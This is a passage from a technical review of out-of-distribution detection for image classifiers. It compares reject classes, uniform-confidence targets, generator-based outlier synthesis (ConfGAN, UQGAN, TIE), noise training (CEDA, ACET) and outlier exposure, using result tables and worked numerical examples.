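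Vernekar and colleagues also apply their objection to ConfGAN. It applies less directly there, because ConfGAN depends less on low confidence spreading from inputs near the data to inputs far away. But the finished classifier is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it too.

### What a reject class changes

The classes stay equally likely at any distance only if all their scores grow at exactly the same rate in every outer region, and a tiny error in the weights breaks that tie. With a reject class, its score only has to grow faster than the others, and a small error doesn't change that.

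Suppose the scores of two known classes grow by 0.1 and 0 per unit of distance along some ray, and the reject score grows by 0.2. At distance 50 the scores are 5, 0 and 10, so the reject class has a probability of 99.3%. The same growth that makes an ordinary ReLU network overconfident now makes the network more confident in rejecting the input. But nothing in the training forces the reject score to grow fastest in every direction, and Vernekar and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it will.

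In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) tested this at extreme distances. They trained classifiers on familiar images plus 300,000 varied outlier images, which they assigned either the uniform target or a reject class. The test inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000, or moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The table gives the share of these inputs that each detector wrongly accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, averaged over five runs.

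| Familiar data | Far-away inputs | Ordinary training | Uniform target | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Random direction | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | Scaled noise | 99.4% | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| SVHN | Random direction | 99.8% | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random direction | 99.7% | 100.0% | 40.0% |
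| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random direction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% |

The uniform target failed almost everywhere, as the theorem predicts. The reject class did better, but unreliably. Its figures of 20%, 40% and 80% have error bars of 20 to 25 points, as would happen if one, two or four of the five runs accepted every far-away input and the rest accepted none. Whether the reject score grows fastest far away seems to depend on the random seed.

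Rashid and colleagues remove this element of chance by changing how the network computes the reject score. An ordinary class score is a weighted sum of the network's last internal features, but their reject score is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with positive weights only. Suppose there is one feature g, a class score of 2g and a reject score of 0.1g² − 5. At g = 10 the class score is higher, at 20 to 5, but at g = 30 the reject score is higher, at 85 to 60, and the gap keeps growing as g increases. They prove that, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, a ReLU network with this extra class labels almost any input as OOD once the input is far enough away. In the far-away tests, the network wrongly accepted no inputs on any dataset.

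### Uniform target or reject class for photos?

Lee and colleagues had also tried a reject class and found it worse than the uniform target. They trained both versions with SVHN digits as the outliers. (Their text names SVHN as the familiar data, but the figures match those of their CIFAR-10 classifier.) Both versions rejected more than 99% of SVHN digits. They did much worse on TinyImageNet and LSUN, which neither had trained on. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photos, the reject-class version rejected 0.0% of the images in each set, while the uniform-target version rejected 9.9% of TinyImageNet and 10.5% of LSUN. The reject-class version was also about a point less accurate on the familiar photos, at 79.6%.

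They attribute the result to overfitting, meaning the reject class learned to recognize little besides the outliers it had trained on. Vernekar and colleagues reply that the OOD samples may not have followed the edge of the familiar data well. The outliers in this comparison were real digits, not generated samples, but the reply still applies because street numbers don't surround photos of animals and vehicles. Both methods failed in this experiment, since the uniform target also did worse than ordinary training on the unseen photos.

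Lee and colleagues probably made the reject class look worse by scoring images only on their reject probability and ignoring how sure the classifier was among the known classes. After training on SVHN, the reject probability mostly measures whether an image looks like a street number, so the detector accepts TinyImageNet photos because they don't. The AUROC of 5.2% suggests that these photos usually got an even lower reject probability than the CIFAR-10 photos, unless tied scores distorted the figure.

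Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an alternative score, the highest probability among the known classes. In the best possible classifier, this equals the probability that the input is in-distribution times the classifier's confidence assuming that it is. Suppose a photo has a reject probability of 0.001 and its most likely known class has a probability of 0.30. The score based on the reject probability alone is 0.999, so the photo looks familiar. The alternative score is 0.30, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject it. Lee and colleagues didn't report this score for the reject class.

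With large and varied sets of outliers, the evidence is mixed. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* found reject classes less competitive than the uniform target. Rashid and colleagues found the opposite on most datasets. Averaged over six OOD test sets, including two kinds of noise, their detectors wrongly accepted these shares:

| Familiar data | Ordinary training | Uniform target | Reject class | Reject class with squared features |
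|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all the versions in exactly the same way and found that they performed similarly. Theirs is the most careful of the three comparisons, and it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in training. The choice may not matter much if the outliers are varied. The argument for the reject class is stronger when outliers lie only close to the data, but the direct evidence for it is a toy experiment in a few dimensions.

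### Does low confidence spread among realistic images?

Few classifiers will ever receive noise multiplied by 10,000, and evidence from more realistic inputs gives more support to training near the data. For their SVHN classifier, Lee and colleagues found real photos more useful as outliers than synthetic noise, and they took this as support for staying close to the data. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that detection improved significantly for text when the outliers were edited to resemble the familiar text more closely. Without those edits, the network could satisfy the penalty by learning an easy cue that separates the outliers from the familiar text.

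*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared SVHN, CIFAR-10 and generated images close to CIFAR-100 as training outliers for CIFAR-100 classifiers. The test images came from TinyImageNet, which was not used for outliers in any run. The paper concludes that training on the close images improves detection. These results show that near outliers can help detect other kinds of photo, but they don't show that confidence is low everywhere.

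Even ordinary training may produce some caution on unusual images. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) measured how predictions changed on eight image and text datasets as inputs became less like the training data. The predictions tended to move towards a constant answer, the best one a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so the probabilities are equal if the classes are equally common.

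Their explanation is that a trained layer responds mainly to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unusual inputs produce other patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds, which alone give roughly the cautious answer. This is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because multiplying an input by a large number makes the internal signal grow, whereas rotating a digit or adding noise to a photo made it shrink in the later layers.

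The drift is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and they say they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go. It also doesn't ensure low confidence. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 80% confidence on SVHN digits.

### Changing the network instead of the training data

Since the theorem holds for any training data, later work changed the network or the way it makes predictions. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the growth of confidence mainly to using a single set of weights. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights. These predictions differ more as the input moves away from the data, which offsets the growing scores.

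But the offset is only partial. Suppose there are two classes, and across the plausible weights the score gap at distance d has a mean of 0.1d and a standard deviation of 0.1d. When d is large, nearly every set of weights gives one class a probability close to 100%, and 84% of them favor the same class, so the average confidence settles at 84%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) states more generally that confidence approaches a constant below 100%, at which the classes need not be equally likely.

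*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* brings predictions far from the data all the way to an even spread over the classes by adding something like an RBF network. The added network uses sums of Gaussian bumps to estimate how common an input is among familiar images and among outliers. The final prediction averages the classifier's prediction and an even spread, weighted by these two estimates. If the outlier bumps are wider, they fade more slowly, so the even spread dominates far away. For example, with a familiar bump of width 1 and an outlier bump of width 2, both with the same center and height, the even spread has 99.99% of the weight at distance 5. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) obtains a similar guarantee by combining the classifier with a second ReLU network that separates familiar inputs from outliers.

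A much simpler change is layer normalization, which rescales the internal values for each input to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Rashid and colleagues note that this keeps the class scores within fixed limits, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalization doesn't have this effect, because after training it rescales inputs using averages from the training data. Ziomek and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers, a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set. Without it, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. Bounded scores can still produce high confidence, since a gap of 10 between the scores of two classes is enough for 99.995%.

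A detector that rejects extremely distant inputs may still accept ordinary unfamiliar images. Rashid and colleagues also tested a detector that fits Gaussian distributions to a network's internal features. It rejected every far-away input but wrongly accepted 38% of the images in the six ordinary test sets when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. The classifier trained with the uniform target accepted 12% of those images but all of the far-away inputs.

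## Which failures does the generator find, and which does it miss?

Training a classifier to be unconfident on one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't reliably make it unconfident on another, so the outcome of joint training depends on which inputs the generator makes. A failure the generator never produces may go uncorrected. Developers can also use the images it does produce to see what the classifier responds to.

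### What the images show about the classifier

Sricharan and Srivastava think a classifier is likely to be overconfident on the incomplete characters that ConfGAN's generator made. This makes sense for a network trained only on whole characters. If a certain hook occurs in just one of the 47 classes, the network can lower its training loss by responding to the hook alone. No training example contains the hook without the rest of the character, so the loss never penalizes the network for ignoring the rest.

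The fragments are only indirect evidence of this, because the paper doesn't report the classifier's confidence on them. Ordinary digit classifiers are often confident on noise, but the generated images don't look like noise. Either ConfGAN missed this failure, or the classifier had already learned to be unsure about noise by the time the researchers sampled the images.

The boundary-seeking generator produced whole characters on the same data. Lee and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST, with a classifier already trained to be unsure about noise. Their generator's images looked less like digits than an ordinary generative adversarial network's, but some still looked like new digits. The generator's loss favors images on which the classifier is unsure, such as a 4 whose top almost closes into a 9. A developer can use these images to find which classes the network confuses, but not which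 unfamiliar inputs it would label confidently.

### Why a generator repeats itself

Generative adversarial networks often produce only a few kinds of image even when the training data contain many, a problem known as mode collapse. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) measured it by training generators on datasets with the same number of images in each class, then using a separate classifier, trained on the same data, to count how many generated images fell into each class. All five popular designs tested showed prominent mode collapse, and further training didn't fix it. Newer designs can do much better at ordinary image generation, as the 2025 experiment with 1,000 kinds of image showed, but a generator of failure inputs has a different reward, so the improvement may not carry over.

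That reward is an average over the generated images, and an average can't exceed its largest value. Suppose one image gives ConfGAN's generator a reward of 1.07 and another gives 1.05. Producing both equally often averages 1.06, while producing only the first averages 1.07. So as long as the classifier and discriminator stay fixed, the generator maximizes its reward by making a single image over and over. Likewise, it minimizes the boundary-seeking loss by repeating the image with the lowest loss.

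In joint training, the other networks also change. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes how, in an ordinary generative adversarial network, the generator settles on one kind of image, the discriminator learns to reject it, and the generator switches to another. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) gives an example in which the training data form several clusters in the plane and the generator cycles between them, producing one at a time.

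In ConfGAN, a changing classifier can cause the same kind of cycle. Suppose there are four kinds of failure, and in each round the generator makes only the kind on which the classifier is most confident. The classifier then lowers its confidence on that kind to 0.30. Its confidence on kinds it corrected in earlier rounds rises by 0.30 per round, because the current images no longer include them.

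| Round | Kind generated | Confidence on A | On B | On C | On D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1 | A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 3 | C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 4 | A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 5 | B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The confidences after round 5 match those after round 2, so the cycle repeats forever and the generator never makes D. If confidence recovered by only 0.20 per round, the generator would make D in round 4. A real generator also changes gradually and can't jump straight to the worst failure, so it may miss a kind of input that looks very different from its current images.

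Keeping the old images in the training set would stop the recovery, and the generator would again reach D in round 4. It might still find new failures after that. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) repeatedly tuned a generator to make digits that a classifier mislabels, and added the results to the classifier's training data each time. After 30 rounds, the newly tuned generator still found kinds of failure that the training data didn't cover. Their images were meant to be recognizable digits. OOD inputs don't have to resemble any digit, so there is even more room for new failures.

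Coverage is also hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of failures. Counting how many of the 47 character classes ConfGAN's images fall into would miss some of the variety, since two very different fragments can get the same label. Researchers instead test the finished classifier on chosen OOD datasets, which gives little information about failures unlike those datasets. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) makes a related objection to generative methods in general: their samples may not accurately represent real unknown data.

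### Gaps around two clouds of points

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* describes a test of the boundary-seeking generator on two Gaussian clouds in two dimensions, where a plot is enough to show whether the generated points surround the data. The points left parts of the clouds' edges uncovered and varied too little to improve OOD detection much. Vernekar and colleagues' later test on a sphere had the same outcome.

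The evidence is a single plot, with no measure of how much of the edge was missing, and the test didn't include ConfGAN.

The edge of a cloud gets much harder to cover as the number of dimensions grows. If the edge lies three standard deviations from the center, it is a circle about 19 units long in two dimensions, a sphere with an area of 113 square units in three, and a surface about 500,000 times the size of a patch with sides of length 1 in ten. Images have thousands of pixel values, although they probably vary in far fewer ways.

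### Penalizing similar images

Lee and colleagues tried to increase variety with a pull-away term, which they add to the generator's loss. They reason that OOD inputs occupy a much larger space than familiar ones, so the generator's outputs should be spread widely. Entropy would measure that spread, but a generative adversarial network doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate it. The pull-away term measures how similar the M images in a batch are instead:

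$$PT = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}^2$$

The sum runs over all pairs in the batch, and c_ij is the cosine similarity of images i and j, treated as vectors of pixel values (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths). For example, suppose a batch has three two-pixel images, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first two have a squared similarity of 0, and each has 0.5 with the third, so the term is 0.33. If all three were the same, it would be 1.

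The results were mixed:

| Classifier | OOD test images | TNR at 95% TPR without the term | With it | AUROC without the term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 98.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 25.4% | 13.2% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 35.0% | 44.8% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
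| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 39.1% | 49.1% | 75.1% | 80.7% |

The SVHN classifier had little room to improve. The CIFAR-10 classifier rejected about ten percentage points more of the TinyImageNet and LSUN photos, but only about half as many house numbers as before. Its AUROC on them still rose, so the ranking improved overall even though fewer house numbers fell below the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photos. Lee and colleagues call the gains relatively marginal or controversial.

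The term measures similarity between pixels, which is a poor guide to whether two images expose the same failure. If a thin white stroke on a black background is moved sideways by its own width, the new image has a squared similarity of 0 to the original, although the classifier may respond to both in the same way. By contrast, two unrelated images of uniform noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, have a squared similarity of about 0.56. The term also compares images only within a batch, so it doesn't stop the generator from returning to failures it produced in earlier rounds.

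### Stepping off the data's surface and along it

Vernekar and colleagues avoid relying on a generator's reward for variety by starting from the training images themselves. They assume that real images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. An OOD image close to the data can then lie just off the surface, or on it but beyond the region that the familiar images occupy. Their method makes both kinds:

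1. Train a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each MNIST image from 784 pixels to eight numbers, and its decoder turns the numbers and a class label back into an image.
2. For a training image x, calculate how the decoder's output changes with each of the eight numbers. These changes give eight directions along the surface. Pick a random direction v of length 1 that is perpendicular to all eight, and move the image off the surface by adding sv, where s is a random distance between 0.1 and 1.
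3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the compressed training images, and find the ellipsoid around its center that contains 95% of them. Draw random points from the surface of this ellipsoid and decode them into images.
4. Train a classifier with a reject class on both kinds of generated image.

The second step is called a null-space perturbation because the perpendicular directions form the null space of the transposed matrix of changes. Suppose images have only two pixels, and familiar images have two equal values. The surface is then a line, and the perpendicular direction raises one pixel while lowering the other by the same amount. Moving the image (0.60, 0.60) a distance of 0.5 in that direction gives (0.95, 0.25).

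On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, steps off the surface mostly changed the background, while points along the surface changed the digit or garment. Even at the largest distance off the surface, the typical change per pixel was only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the off-surface images were probably still readable digits. A classifier trained to reject them might also reject a real digit from a noisy scanner.

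The next table shows the share of OOD images that each classifier wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. NotMNIST contains letters in various typefaces.

| Familiar data | OOD test images | Ordinary confidence | Boundary-seeking generator | Perturbed and decoded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 13.1% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
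| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 83.1% | 78.9% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | MNIST, digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST, classes 5–9 | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

The method did far better than the boundary-seeking generator in most tests, but slightly worse on unseen digits. Accuracy on the familiar classes changed by less than a point. Vernekar and colleagues take the detection results as evidence that their images cover the edge of the data better.

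Better coverage may not explain the whole gain, since the new classifier also had a reject class, while the older one had a uniform target. The settings were also chosen using NotMNIST for the MNIST classifiers and EMNIST for the Fashion-MNIST ones, which favors the method on those test sets. That choice can't explain the large gain on EMNIST letters when MNIST is the familiar data.

Each MNIST image has 784 pixels and eight surface directions, which leaves 776 perpendicular directions to sample. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that covering all of them would take a lot of computation, but a few samples per image were enough in their tests. They used only greyscale images and left colour photos to later work.

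*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) applies a similar idea to a classifier's internal features instead of to image pixels. It places outliers along directions in which the features of each familiar class vary little. With these outliers, the classifier detected OOD images close to the familiar data better than it did with outliers from Gaussian noise or a diffusion model.

### Surrounding each class separately

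In UQGAN, Oberdiek and colleagues still train the generator and classifier together, but they surround each class separately with generated images. They first train an autoencoder to compress familiar images into short codes and decode them back into images. The generator then takes random numbers and a class label, and produces a code for an image that should lie just outside that class. The decoder turns this code into an image for training the classifier.

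Three terms shape the generator's codes. The first comes from a discriminator and pulls the codes towards those of real images in the class. The second rewards images that the classifier places outside the class, so this generator is boundary-seeking too. The third spreads the codes around the class. For two generated codes that lie at an angle a from each other, as seen from the code of a real image, the third term is

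$$-\log\left(\frac{a}{\pi}\right)$$

with the angle in radians. Codes on opposite sides of the real image have no penalty, codes at a right angle have a penalty of 0.69, and codes only 9 degrees apart have a penalty of 3.0. A generator that bunches its codes together therefore pays heavily. Increasing the weight of this term improved performance up to a point.

The classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of a softmax. If the generator makes an image just outside "cat", only the cat output trains on it, so even if the image looks like a dog, it doesn't teach the classifier to be unsure about dogs. In a test with two overlapping Gaussian clouds, the generator produced points surrounding both clouds without earlier training on out-of-distribution points.

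Oberdiek and colleagues also tested GEN, an older method that trains a generator on compressed images but doesn't give it class labels. The first results column below is for their yes-or-no classifier without generated images.

| Familiar data | No generator | Boundary-seeking generator of Lee and colleagues | GEN | UQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five classes | 97.1% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
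| CIFAR-10, five classes | 72.5% | 73.3% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 63.0% | 68.7% | 77.4% | 80.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 100 classes | 55.2% | 60.0% | 84.7% | 79.3% |

These AUROCs suggest that much of the gain on photos comes from working with compressed images rather than from surrounding each class separately. GEN came within three points of UQGAN on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and beat it on TinyImageNet, although its TinyImageNet results varied a lot between runs. Averaging UQGAN's predictions over random deletions of network units raised its AUROC to 95.0% on TinyImageNet and 89.6% on CIFAR-10.

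Training on generated images also improved accuracy on familiar photos in two of the three photo datasets. Relative to training the same classifier without them, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.9% to 56.6% on CIFAR-100, but fell from 35.2% to 34.3% on TinyImageNet.

Compression also limits which failures UQGAN can find. The autoencoder learns only from familiar images, so its decoder may be unable to produce very different ones from any code. Oberdiek and colleagues say compression also removes the small pixel patterns that adversarial attacks exploit. The images UQGAN made for MNIST and CIFAR-10 resembled the requested class but could still be told apart from real examples. On CIFAR-10, the classifier without the extra averaging accepted 46% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

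### Inverting the classifier after every epoch

TIE, the method of Suhail and colleagues that stores generated images for a reject class, stands for training, inversion and exclusion. Inversion means making images that lead the classifier to give requested outputs. The method works as follows:

1. Add a reject class to the classifier and fill it with images of Gaussian noise.
2. Train the classifier for one epoch on the real images and the reject class. Weight the classes to correct for their different sizes.
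3. Train the generator against the current classifier. The generator receives random numbers and a random set of class probabilities, and learns to make an image that gets the class with the highest requested probability.
4. Calculate the classifier's uncertainty on every real training image. Set a threshold at the average plus half a standard deviation.
5. Add generated images with uncertainty above this threshold to the reject class, then return to step 2.

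In the experiments, this ran for 20 epochs and added about 1,000 images per class in each epoch. For MNIST, the added images outnumber the real training digits by more than three to one.

The measure of uncertainty for K outputs, including the reject class, simplifies to

$$u = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2\right)$$

Uncertainty is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when the probability is spread evenly. If an MNIST classifier with 11 outputs gives one class 90% and divides the rest equally, its uncertainty is 0.21. At 99%, it is 0.02. If uncertainty on the real digits averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the threshold is 0.05, so an image classified with 90% confidence joins the reject class and one classified with 99% confidence does not.

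The threshold falls as the classifier becomes more confident about real images, so late in training an image can count as uncertain even if the classifier is fairly confident about it. In the example, any image below about 98% confidence counts. The rule still excludes the most confident failures, which get the highest reward in ConfGAN.

The generator's loss doesn't reward such extreme failures either. It combines a cross-entropy term for the requested class with a KL term, weighted a tenth as much, for the full set of requested probabilities. With 11 outputs, a random request typically gives its top class a probability of about 30%. If the cross-entropy term uses only that top class, the combined loss is lowest when the classifier's confidence in it is about 94%.

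A third term in the loss is meant to keep the generated images varied by comparing their internal features. However, the printed formula rewards similar images, because it adds one minus the similarity to a loss that the generator minimizes. The sign is probably an error in the paper, since Suhail and colleagues describe the term as increasing diversity and raise its weight during training to search more widely.

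The generated images looked like noise at first and gradually turned into recognizable examples of their classes. Suhail and colleagues compared TIE with a classifier whose reject class contained only a fixed set of noise images. An MNIST classifier trained with TIE put 89.5% of Fashion-MNIST images in the reject class, compared with 23.4% for fixed noise. The TIE classifier rejected at least 98% of the images in each of the other four test sets.

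The paper's finding of almost no wrongly accepted images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST applies only to a second check, run on images that the classifier did not put in the reject class. This check uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's features inside the classifier lie from those of the training classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the check wrongly accepted an average of 0.2% of the unfamiliar images that reached it for MNIST and 3.0% for Fashion-MNIST.

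Results for the CIFAR-10 classifier were weaker. The last column gives the share of the remaining images that the second check accepted, using whichever of four scores worked best on that test set.

| OOD test images | Put in reject class with fixed noise | Put in reject class with TIE | Remaining images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.9% | 97.8% | 12.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 36.8% | 95.7% | 53.1% |
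| SVHN | 25.1% | 88.2% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 83.6% | 66.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.0% | 81.4% | 66.6% |

TIE's first stage failed to put 16.4% of the CIFAR-100 images in the reject class, and the second check accepted 66.2% of those, so the two stages together accepted about 11%. This isn't directly comparable with the 43% that Zheng and colleagues' method accepted on the same pair of datasets, because TIE's first stage has no threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photos. The classifier was 85.5% accurate, so it may have put up to 14.5% of the familiar photos in the reject class too.

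Choosing the best score separately for each test set also requires knowing what kind of OOD image will arrive. The Mahalanobis distance worked well for MNIST but accepted more than 90% of the remaining images from SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The results don't show how TIE would work with large photos or a strong modern classifier, because all six datasets contain small images and Suhail and colleagues used small networks trained from scratch. Their TinyImageNet network classified only 54.8% of familiar photos correctly.

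### Searching a compressed space in 2026

Two methods from 2026 also search a compressed space for useful outliers. *Learning to Explore* (2026) works with graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. It first organizes the compressed space, then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach an agent where to place outliers. The search is learned, as in ConfGAN, whereas Vernekar and colleagues place outliers by a fixed rule.

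*Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) selects points in the compressed space that have little support from familiar data, using a measure based on how much work it takes to move one distribution onto another. The points must also stay close enough in meaning to a familiar example and decode into a valid image or time series. None of these conditions involves the classifier's confidence, so the method may produce many outliers that the classifier is already unsure about.

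## Can other sources of training inputs do the generator's job?

The confidence loss needs OOD inputs, but its formula doesn't require them to come from a generator. Random noise takes the fewest resources because it needs neither a second network nor outside data. A developer can also collect real images from elsewhere, or make outliers once with networks that stay fixed while the classifier trains.

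### Noise images, with and without a search

Hein and colleagues proposed two methods that use noise. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to every batch and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. Some of these images start as uniform noise and others as training images with their pixels shuffled, which keeps the mix of bright and dark values realistic. A blur then makes neighbouring pixels similar, and a final step rescales the contrast. The developer only needs to know that such noise will almost never look like a real example.

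Hein and colleagues expected that CEDA might need too many samples to lower confidence everywhere. In their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), projected gradient descent (PGD) first changes each noise image to make the classifier's answer worse. Hein and colleagues write the loss as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(u)\right]$$

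Here z is a noise image, u is any image whose pixels each differ from those of z by at most ε, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The quantity after "max" is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, plus the constant log K, so the classifier's target is the same as in Lee and colleagues' method. Setting ε to 0 gives CEDA. The paper gives a search radius ε of 0.3 for greyscale images and 0.1 for colour images, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

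Like ConfGAN, ACET searches for inputs on which the classifier fails while the classifier trains to correct those failures. But ACET starts each search from fresh noise, so it doesn't have to train a generator, which could collapse into producing the same few inputs.

The search takes a lot of computation, though. By the earlier count, an ordinary training step takes three units, and adding an equal number of noise images doubles that to six. A 40-step search adds 80 more, for a total of 86, compared with roughly 9 to 21 for joint training with a generator.

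The table gives average confidence on OOD images:

| Familiar data | OOD test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 55.1% | 43.5% |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 72.2% | 36.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
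| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Both methods lowered confidence to 10%, an even spread over ten classes, on noise like that used in training. Noise training also worked well when the familiar and unfamiliar images looked very different. It did not make the CIFAR-10 classifier less confident about other photos. Hein and colleagues attribute this to the similar structure of those photos and the CIFAR-10 images.

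The small change on EMNIST is partly reasonable, since a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero, and a classifier should then be confident. Grayscale CIFAR-10 photos give a clearer test because none resembles a digit. The ordinary MNIST classifier gave one of these photos 99.6% confidence, while the ACET classifier's confidence never exceeded 29.6% on any of them.

Test error on the familiar images hardly changed. On MNIST, it was 0.51% with ordinary training, 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET. In the same order, it was 3.53%, 3.50% and 3.52% on SVHN, and 8.87%, 8.87% and 8.44% on CIFAR-10. The largest increase, with CEDA on MNIST, was 23 more misread digits in 10,000.

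### Real images from elsewhere

Noise lacks the edges, textures and objects of a photo, so a classifier can learn to recognize it without learning anything about unfamiliar photos. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses a large collection of real images as outliers, with the same even-spread target. The method takes a classifier that has finished ordinary training and trains it for ten more epochs on familiar images and outliers together, with a weight of 0.5 on the penalty.

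The outliers for the small-image classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web photos. For larger photos they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and for text from Wikipedia. The researchers removed the web photos that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. Other pictures of cats and trucks may have remained, which would lower confidence on familiar photos, as the overlap formula predicts. The researchers chose the weight so that the effect on accuracy was negligible.

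The next table gives averages over ten runs and many OOD test sets. The last two columns show the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD images.

| Familiar data | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with outliers | Familiar images rejected, ordinary | Familiar images rejected, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
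| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The method also worked for text, raising AUROC from 61.6% to 89.3% for a movie-review classifier and from 82.1% to 99.3% for a question classifier.

Outlier exposure also takes little extra computation. The experiments often used only about 1% of the 80 million images, or 800,000. Ten epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photos add another 500,000, for a total of 1.3 million images processed. An ordinary run of 100 epochs processes 5 million, so outlier exposure would add about a quarter to the computation.

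The outliers don't have to resemble the inputs that arrive later. For example, an SVHN classifier trained with photos of natural scenes as outliers became better at detecting emojis. But the outliers have to be varied. Lee and colleagues had already found that SVHN digits alone are poor outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either.

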